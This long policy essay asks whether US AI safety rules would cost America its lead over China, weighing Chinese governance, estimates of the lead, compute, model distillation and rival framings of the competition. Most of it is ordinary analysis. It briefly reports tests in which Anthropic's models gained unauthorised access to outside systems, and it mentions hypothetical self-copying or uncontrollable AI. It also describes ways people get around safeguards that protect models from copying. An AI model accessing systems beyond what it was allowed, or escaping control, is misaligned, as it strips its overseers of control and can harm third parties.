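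Some of this may become law. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes a path from the Framework to national standards, then to industry-specific rules, and finally to company practice. This process has begun for agents. In a May 2026 policy, officials told developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and they have started drafting a mandatory safety standard, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Until Beijing finishes that standard, the firmest Chinese rules concern the content that models produce for the public, and most of its guidance on losing control of a model remains advisory.

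### The costs of giving orders

A government that can act without much consent can also do expensive damage before anyone persuades it to stop. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. At more than $34 billion, it would have been the largest share sale in history. Over the next two years, the authorities fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, pulled the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

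Officials had defensible reasons for some of these actions, such as Alibaba's treatment of merchants. But founders and investors learned that a business could lose most of its value in a week, with no court to stop it. Venture investment in China fell sharply afterwards, just before the boom in generative AI. A property slump, the pandemic and American restrictions also contributed, so it is uncertain how much of the fall the crackdown caused.

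Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) argues that China's leaders have generally avoided harming themselves in this way by combining firm political control with selective economic openness. On that account, the crackdown was a lapse. Correcting it still depended on the leadership choosing to do so.

Subsidies caused other problems. After Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, local governments rushed to join in. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, promised a plant costing well over $15 billion, hired a famous Taiwanese engineer, and collapsed without producing a commercial chip. In July 2022, the authorities put the national fund's president, Ding Wenwu, under investigation. They also investigated people from the company that managed the fund. The money was not all wasted, since the fund backed working manufacturers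 such as SMIC.

Orders about chips bear most directly on premise 2. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, it had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, that the training runs kept failing, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia and missed its planned release. Beijing may gain from this policy if Huawei's chips improve. In the meantime, a government that needed no one's consent had delayed a frontier model without any safety review.

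### Bargaining below the leadership

For decades, some China scholars have disputed the idea that a single commander directs China's government. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects in *Policy Making in China* (1988) and found authority divided among ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank could not give each other orders, so they bargained, and a project could stall for years. Officials argued about the Three Gorges dam from the 1950s until 1992, when about a third of the delegates in a normally obedient legislature declined to vote for it.

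Sebastian Heilmann explains how a directive system still changes, through local trials that the centre later spreads. Yuen Yuen Ang calls a similar pattern "directed improvisation". In her account, Beijing clearly forbids some things, clearly permits others, and is often deliberately vague about the rest, which lets local officials experiment and the centre disown the failures.

Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI policy, and seven of them signed the 2023 measures on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence over AI policy. Local enthusiasm for AI has also produced waste. In 2025, MIT Technology Review relayed Chinese press reports that as much as 80% of newly built computing capacity stood idle.

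None of these agencies has a veto in Tsebelis's sense, because the top leadership can overrule them all. But leaders only have time to take up a few questions personally. China moves fast on those, while on the others its officials may negotiate for as long as officials elsewhere.

### Orders from Washington

The American government has also governed AI by command this year, with uneven results. The Pentagon's January requirement to deploy new models within 30 days of release applies only to its own organisations. Enow notes that the requirement operates within existing law and under congressional oversight. It speeds up military use of AI but not the development of models.

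In May, President Trump was about to sign an order under which the government would test powerful models 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, citing the lead over China. The order he signed two weeks later, on 2 June, creates a voluntary testing programme. The only change Sheehan mentions from the earlier version is that the testing period is 30 days instead of 90. No legislature or court took part in either decision.

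The Commerce Department's order later that month led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, has almost no force. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September, and AP described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

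The difference comes largely from what Congress has authorised. Presidents have broad statutory powers over exports and their own departments, but no comparable power to make a company test a model before releasing it at home. A new president can also quickly revoke a predecessor's executive measures. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report their largest training runs and share safety results, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

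### Stopping dangerous work

A directive government that can start AI projects quickly may also be able to stop them quickly. *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts an American habit of allowing things until somebody bans them with a Chinese system in which the state might close a company or jail its staff. The essay gives no example of the Chinese government halting an AI project, and it warns against trusting the Communist Party's intentions.

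China already has most of the legal means to require testing for dangerous capabilities. The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that regulators who can make companies test for 31 kinds of forbidden content could also make them test whether their models help with biological weapons. According to Compliance Week, extending the existing assessment to dangerous capabilities would require new standards but no new legal theory. The exemption for in-house work would remain a gap, since a model can be dangerous before the public uses it.

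Beijing has stopped products at short notice. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading chatbots switched off photo recognition to prevent cheating. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the new rules approached. The industry ministry also acted quickly after three students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance. Less than three weeks later, it told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and to tighten control of software updates.

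In each of these cases the state restricted a consumer product, and in the Xiaomi case it did so after people had died. There is no public record of Beijing stopping the training or release of a frontier model because it feared a catastrophe. It might have done so privately, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. But promoting innovation is the "first priority" in the new Framework, so the government does not seem to be looking for reasons to halt its leading companies. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which examines a proposed treaty with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, concludes that the plan would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party government.

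*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) goes further and argues that authoritarian states are as unable as democracies to hold autonomous AI to account. It compares them to a strict regime that cannot keep polluted air from crossing its border. The claim seems too strong for models that run in large data centres, which officials can find and disconnect. It fits better when a model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, are public. Many of China's leading developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run the models. Beijing could order such a model off the market within hours but would have no way to recall the copies already downloaded.

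## How many months of lead a slower pace costs

Premise 3 is that if American companies had to wait for approval as Chinese ones do, the delay would be long enough to lose the lead. The remaining lead would be *L* − *d* + *r*, where *L* is the lead, *d* is the American delay and *r* is how much China slows down when America does. Analysts have measured the lead many times, but have only begun to estimate China's slowdown.

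### Measuring the lead

Sacks's figure of six to nine months is close to what most measurements show. The best known comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American.

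DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April, seven and a half months earlier. But the margin of error for DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147.2. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that margin covers about five months of progress. Averaging over many models removes much of this noise, though a reported change of a month or two still doesn't mean much.

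Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. This is only a rough guide to China's lag. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, but OpenAI has released open weights too, and Alibaba sells some of its best models only as a service.

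The four-month figure also depends on how the gap is measured. The average gap was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model may be many points behind a rival that is only weeks old. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 lists these irregular releases among the problems in estimating any gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

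Government testers have reached similar figures. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A joint American and British assessment later put Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed the assessment in an interview with the council's president, Froman.

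Rankings based on users' preferences make the gap look much smaller. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the American advantage on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. In July Kimi K3 finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says the Stanford report suggests that China has largely erased the American advantage. But a model can win votes with pleasant answers to everyday questions and still be poor at long technical work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that by late November a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model at 47. Part of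 that difference comes from a recent change in how the firm calculates its scores.

All of these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the American lead for this, which would make the lead about nine months. This is one person's estimate, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

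Another limitation is that the comparisons measure how long ago the United States was where China is now, whereas premise 3 depends on how long China will take to reach the current US level. As scaling01 explains, the second gap is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast of China's compute, talent and rate of progress. If those stay roughly as they were, seven months is a reasonable estimate. If China is about to lose access to chips, the true figure could be much longer.

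### Compute, copying and the missing months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how long the American lead should be, given each side's compute. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months. Drawing on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, IFP estimated that Chinese companies win back about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models without permission.

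80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is consistent with the arithmetic. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each is worth 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

Distillation saves so much because the leading developers now use expensive training methods. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and the model tries different approaches. Many attempts fail, but the developer still pays for the compute they use. American firms use more than half their compute for methods of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that trains its model on the finished solutions can skip much of this trial and error. When DeepSeek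 trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

A company copying a model can also target a particular skill by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, explains. The same technique has ordinary uses, and many companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation, and in September it said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

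A follower can also benefit from a leader's work without access to its model. ChinaTalk imagines two otherwise identical laboratories, one of which waits a few months and buys its training data at a tenth of the price. It gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Knowing that something can be done also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information.

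How much distillation contributes to China's progress is still in dispute. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks that the gap, which the Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation, a proportion close to IFP's.

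ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. This is hard to reconcile with its other adjustment. If the true lead is nine months and compute accounts for 13, drafting explains only the four-month difference. Both adjustments can be right only if the 13-month figure is also too low, perhaps because it also excludes unreleased models.

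Chinese companies might instead be getting more out of each chip. Their efficiency innovations are admired, but ChinaTalk notes that these spread to American laboratories too. It also cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect a laboratory with less compute to discover better methods faster, since it can run fewer experiments.

### Cutting compute

The United States could slow down by limiting the compute companies put into their models or by limiting their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up part of the US lead, but probably not all of it.

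IFP's figures allow a rough calculation of how many months of lead a cut in compute would take away. The numbers in this table are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that every doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months and that China's compute doesn't change.

| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying closes half the gap | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
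|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut to one half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut to one quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

Leaving aside what the follower gains by copying, halving American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months, and cutting it to a quarter shortens the lead by 6.5. Once copying is counted, the result depends on whether it closes a share of the gap or a fixed number of months. If it closes a share, even the deeper cut leaves a lead of more than three months, but if it closes a fixed number of months, the lead disappears.

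A constant share seems much more plausible, because a model has to be better than the copier's own to teach it much. In the last column, where American compute is cut to a quarter, China gains 6.5 months from models that are no better than its own by the end. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apparently sees the same limit. He told his AI staff to stop distilling other companies' models. His reasoning, according to a Chinese press report relayed in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If copying recovers a constant share, the lead vanishes only when American compute falls to China's level, a cut of about 94%.

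The calculation assumes a single cut, after which American compute grows again as fast as China's. A permanent ceiling would reduce the lead far more. Each time China doubled its compute, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of lead before drafting. After four doublings, the two countries would be level.

It is also unclear how large a remaining lead would satisfy anyone. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead they hold. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She got the impression that they always wanted a larger lead. Premise 3 at least sets a limit, because the lead is lost when China draws level.

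### Holding finished models back

Laboratories could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model, to allow time for testing. Capabilities would grow as fast as before, so this isn't pacing. ChinaTalk argues that American regulation seems to be heading this way, and that the delay would probably preserve the true lead and might even widen it, because Chinese companies would have less American work to build on.

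Suppose American companies hold every new model for six months longer than they do now, and Chinese companies get half their speed from new American models. For six months no new American model appears, so Chinese companies make three months of progress instead of six. The public lead falls from seven months to four because the best American model on sale has not improved. The lead that counts unreleased models grows from nine months to twelve. In the formula, *r* is 3 in both cases, but *d* is 6 for the models on sale and 0 for the models in the laboratory.

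ChinaTalk's own example is more favourable to delay. In it, drafting is worth about six months to China, and a six-month hold would deprive Chinese companies of roughly all of that benefit, so the public lead would hardly change. But the benefit of delay is limited. If copying is worth 6.5 months in total, as IFP estimates, losing American models altogether would set China back by only about that much.

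By the same calculation, the 90-day testing period in the order that Trump declined to sign would have shortened the public lead by about six weeks. The 30 days in the voluntary programme that replaced the order would shorten the lead by about two weeks. American companies would lose a seven-month public lead only if they held models back for around 14 months longer than they do now.

Elbaum proposes such a delay for military reasons. A company that builds a model with breakthrough capabilities would give the Pentagon a period of exclusive access before releasing it to the public. He wants to protect the American lead, since an adversary can't distil a model that isn't available. A waiting period for safety tests would have the same effect, provided nobody steals the model in the meantime.

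ChinaTalk expects that American laboratories would lose some revenue but doubts that the lost sales would necessarily go to Chinese ones. Anthropic has already accepted such a loss to prevent copying, and its new safeguards may reduce its revenue by about 5–7%, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The price of the rules people have proposed

Most safety legislation is much less demanding than halving compute. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of the main American proposals of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

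Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training OpenAI's next big model would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the full burden closer to 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected advocates to ask for next.

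Alexander put the American compute advantage at ten to one, lower than IFP's later figure. A 2% increase in costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by about three days. If the rules added 10%, five times his estimate, the loss would be about two weeks. Ten rules of that size would double the cost of training and shorten the lead by more than three months, so the burden could become serious if legislators kept adding rules.

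He concludes that the effect is too small for anyone to be sure of its sign. Rules that make companies secure their data centres against a rogue AI also keep out Chinese spies. Chip tracking would help to catch smugglers. A modest law now might also prevent a minor disaster that would frighten Congress into passing a much harsher one. These benefits are hard to quantify, but they don't have to be large to offset a loss of only three days.

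A weakness of this method is that it treats delay as a sum of money. A company can hire more testers, but it can't pay to shorten a 90-day wait set by law. Waiting periods therefore belong with the release delays above, where the loss was weeks instead of days. Alexander also warns that his estimate doesn't cover laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's original act, which could discourage thousands of small firms without raising training costs.

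Together, these numbers count against premise 3 for most of the measures Congress and the states have considered. Disclosure rules, audits and a test lasting a few months would leave most of the lead intact. The premise is more convincing for a long suspension of frontier training or a permanent ceiling on compute, if China didn't do the same.

### Chips and safeguards against copying

Decisions about chips can change the lead far more than safety rules can. Alexander uses IFP's earlier projections for 2026, in which the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. At the same 3.25 months per doubling, going from ten times to twice as much would eventually set the United States back about seven and a half months, more than its entire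 present lead. Sacks says that every month counts, yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House, as 80,000 Hours points out.

The actual ratio has depended on both governments. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies rented chips abroad instead, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

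A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Reuters story carried by The Business Times. Its next flagship might then not appear until mid-2027. DeepSeek may suffer less because it is moving to Huawei's chips, which analysts think could fill part of the gap by 2027.

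American companies have meanwhile tried to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new measures have cut the data harvested by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. One of Reuters' sources says the next flagship model from China's Z.ai is late partly because of these safeguards.

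The safeguards against distillation may not last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on the reconstructions. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the model's edits and commands, and can test which ones work. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. Anthropic is more hopeful and claims that closing the loopholes around both chips and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would profit from the policies it recommends.

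If the safeguards stopped all copying, the lead would grow towards the 13 months that compute implies. But an American slowdown would no longer slow China too, because China would no longer be copying American work. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by the full 3.25 months instead of about 1.6, but the remaining lead would be 9.75 months instead of 4.9. A country that wants room to slow down therefore has good reason to stop the copying first.

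### If progress starts to compound

These calculations all assume that a month of progress is worth about the same whenever it happens. Recursive self-improvement could make that assumption false, because a short delay at the wrong moment might then matter more than a long delay today.

So far the evidence for such an acceleration is mixed. An August 2026 IFP report notes that Anthropic's tests show its recent models improving faster than the earlier trend, while Epoch's independent measurements show no recent speed-up. IFP also says that fully automated research might only maintain the current rate of progress.

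Suppose that progress accelerates and that China follows the same path seven months behind. A three-month American delay would still reduce the lead to four months, but the United States could be further ahead in ability because each month would contain more progress. At the present rate, a seven-month lead is worth about eight points on Epoch's index. If progress became four times faster, a four-month lead would be worth almost 19 points.

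The danger is greater if only one country limits automated research. In one version of ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies would limit it while Chinese companies remained free to use it. If that made Chinese research twice as fast as American research, a seven-month American lead would disappear in seven months. Chip counts would not reveal the loss, because the United States would have slowed its research without giving up compute. The lead would start to shrink only after China had built a system that could do the research, with a sixteenth of the compute and no finished American system to copy. American officials might not know this had happened, because Chinese companies could keep the system to themselves.

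## How the competition is described, and what a lead would be worth

The value of a seven-month lead depends on what a country can do with it. Premise 4 is that losing the lead is worse than the mistakes that deliberation would have prevented, so anyone who accepts it needs to estimate roughly how bad losing would be. People in Washington and Beijing disagree about this partly because they have different contests in mind. These include a short race for a decisive advantage, a slow contest over who uses AI most widely, a struggle between political systems over the world's rules, and a danger to both countries regardless of who is ahead.

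Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If Chinese systems could break into American weapons and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, that would be a serious advantage, regardless of benchmark rankings.

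### A sprint to a decisive prize

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known account of the sprint in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. A country one to three years ahead at that point could have as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it destroyed most of a large army in six weeks and lost a few hundred soldiers.

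That would be a decisive strategic advantage, and Aschenbrenner's proposals follow from it. He wanted AI companies to guard their models and research as closely as weapons secrets, and he wanted the biggest data centres built in the United States or allied democracies. He expected the government to eventually run the work, much as it had run the atomic bomb project.

Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to a fight between Second World War Marines and medieval swordsmen. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on.

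Three years is about five times the present American lead, so the comparison with swordsmen is of little use for judging today's gap at today's pace, but it becomes more useful if progress speeds up. If AI improved four times as fast, a country nine months behind would trail by as much in ability as a country three years behind does now. On this description, most of the value of a lead comes from the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

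Even then, somebody has to turn the model into power. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained military units. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government could field some new capabilities within weeks, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating a swarm. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which need little besides software, but less so for weapons that a factory must first build. China also has hundreds of nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find a way to disable even a nuclear arsenal, and something like that would have to be true for the sprint to win a decisive advantage.

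A government that expected a lead in AI to bring a large advantage might also try to stop its rival from gaining one. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to building AI with general human-level ability. In that case, a growing lead would make the leading country less safe for a time.

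### A contest of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, ties a lead's value to diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its armed forces. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that diffusion decided which countries gained most from past industrial revolutions, and that inventing a technology first or dominating the newest industry mattered less.

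Ding examines three industrial revolutions. Historians often explain Britain's early rise by its dominance in cotton and steam, but Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading industrial economy, because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan's success in memory chips and consumer electronics convinced many Americans that it would overtake them. Japan did not, and Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

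In each case, the winner had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to their own line of work. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that produce them "skill infrastructure". He has also found that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of diffusion, so anyone who judges its power by its patents and scientific papers will overrate it.

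If Ding is right, a seven-month lead at the frontier is worth little, because the gains from a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive and go to whoever uses it best. The policy that follows is to train people and help ordinary firms adopt AI. Deliberation would still do harm where it slows the use of AI. A three-month test before a model's release would hardly matter, but slow drug approvals or a decade of waiting for a power line could matter a great deal.

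Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, gives another reason to doubt that speed is a strategy. In *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), he identified seven qualities that competitive societies have shared through history, including effective institutions, shared opportunity, a habit of learning and adapting, and a degree of diversity and pluralism. Being first with a particular technology is not one of them. He also warns that a country can have too much of a good quality, as when national ambition turns into overreach.

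The weakness of this case is that it rests on Ding's study of three past industrial revolutions, in which people had to learn to run the new machines. AI might spread faster, since anyone can instruct it in plain language and it can write much of the software needed to fit it into a business. Ding's theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it wouldn't reassure a general who expects a crisis over Taiwan in two years.

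People who agree that diffusion matters also disagree about what to do. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, calls the competition "a marathon, not a sprint" and says the winner will be whoever innovates and wins customers worldwide fastest. It concludes that Washington should regulate lightly and stop relying on export controls. It reasons partly that Chinese industries are "very lightly regulated", which seems inconsistent with the tests and filings required of Chinese chatbots.

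In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) suggests that the two governments have chosen different contests, with the United States running sprints and China a marathon. If so, each could win the contest it cares about, and the number of months separating their best models would not show who was ahead.

### A contest between political systems

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe a continuing contest over whether democracies or authoritarian governments will set the rules for AI. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, China does not match them until 2029 or 2030, and democracies write the rules in the meantime. In the other, Washington has left many loopholes in its export controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference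 by putting them to use faster.

Anthropic gives a serious reason to care who wins. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. If it let a government suppress its people permanently, losing the lead could be as serious as a catastrophic mistake, because no later success would repair the harm.

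It is less clear that an American lead would prevent this. The Chinese government built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with facial recognition and other tools that did not require a lead at the frontier. An American lead might limit what Beijing can sell to other governments and how far it can threaten its neighbours, but Beijing would still have these tools at home.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and defend each other with AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression themselves, and he hopes every country will eventually want to join. American Global Strategies shares the aim but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about chips. It quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". If standards follow market share, America should sell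 as much as it can. Anthropic thinks influence comes mainly from having the most capable models, so it wants to withhold the chips that would help a rival build them.

The European Union shows that a government can set rules without leading in technology. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how European standards on privacy and chemicals spread around the world because companies wanted to sell in the EU's large market and preferred to make one version of a product. But Bradford's examples are mostly commercial, and a European product standard would not stop a foreign government from spying on its own citizens.

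This description is also hard to use as an argument against deliberation, because if the aim is to preserve government by consent, a country that gives up consent in order to win has lost part of what it was competing for. Amodei recognizes this problem and wants Congress to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests that a court or legal panel should be able to switch such weapons off.

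### A shared hazard

In the fourth description, an accident with advanced AI would harm everyone, whichever country caused it. Chen (2026) takes this view in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the state-run Global Times under a sub-headline that no winner can escape the risks. Chen mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and OpenAI's announcement that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber capability. These were American models, so leading had not kept the United States safe from them, and if anything the leading country meets each new danger first.

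Some Americans agree. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about extinction, told NBC that without international coordination the United States would be "running the same race with China". Business Day's *Trump criticises ‘very negative forces’ raising AI concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as saying this could be equally dangerous. This view supports joint rules or a joint slowdown.

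How much of the hazard is shared depends on the accident. An engineered virus or an AI system that copied itself across the internet would cross borders, but a failure inside one country's power grid would mostly hurt that country. Beijing also benefits from describing the hazard as shared, since shared rules that came with looser export controls would help Chinese companies. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". According to Rapley, the Chinese position is that Americans who fear their own systems are welcome to slow them down, while China doesn't intend to slow its own. A government could take this position and still believe that the danger is shared.

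### Abiri's three promises

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that the United States and China are rivals and that national security is the goal, but he argues against giving up safety rules to pursue it. People who favour this approach, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, promise a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security, and he thinks all three promises are false.

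Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a durable lead. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model in Arena's user votes fell from 9.3% to 1.7%. Over 2024, the gap on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The American advantage shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri attributes this to how unusually easily AI spreads. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in two years.

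Abiri's figures make the lead look more fragile than it is. A gap on a test shrinks automatically when the leader nears a perfect score, as happened on MMLU. An advance loses its value within months, as he says, but the United States has kept making new ones. He is right that no single burst of speed has produced a lasting gap, but a country might still reasonably want to stay seven months ahead, year after year.

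To counter the promise of faster innovation, Abiri cites cases where regulation coincided with faster approvals. A 1992 law let the American drug regulator collect fees and commit to review deadlines. After that law and later ones that extended the reforms, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms test new products under supervision, shortened authorisation times by 40%.

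These examples compare good regulation with bad regulation. Frontier developers in America currently face no approval queue, so the drug regulator's experience shows how to run a queue well but doesn't show that having one is faster than having none. Abiri concedes that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that America's 2010 banking law cost banks more than $50 billion a year. Scott Alexander estimates that the main American safety proposals would shorten the lead by about three days, which supports Abiri's conclusion better than most of Abiri's own evidence.

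The promise of greater security matters most for premise 4. Abiri applies a timetable that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023 to deregulation. In the near term, Abiri expects fewer rules to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. He fears that AI will later help people make biological weapons, after governments have dismantled the screening that might have prevented it. He then fears that companies will build uncontrollable systems because each is afraid of being second. If both countries reason this way, each one's rush endangers both. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

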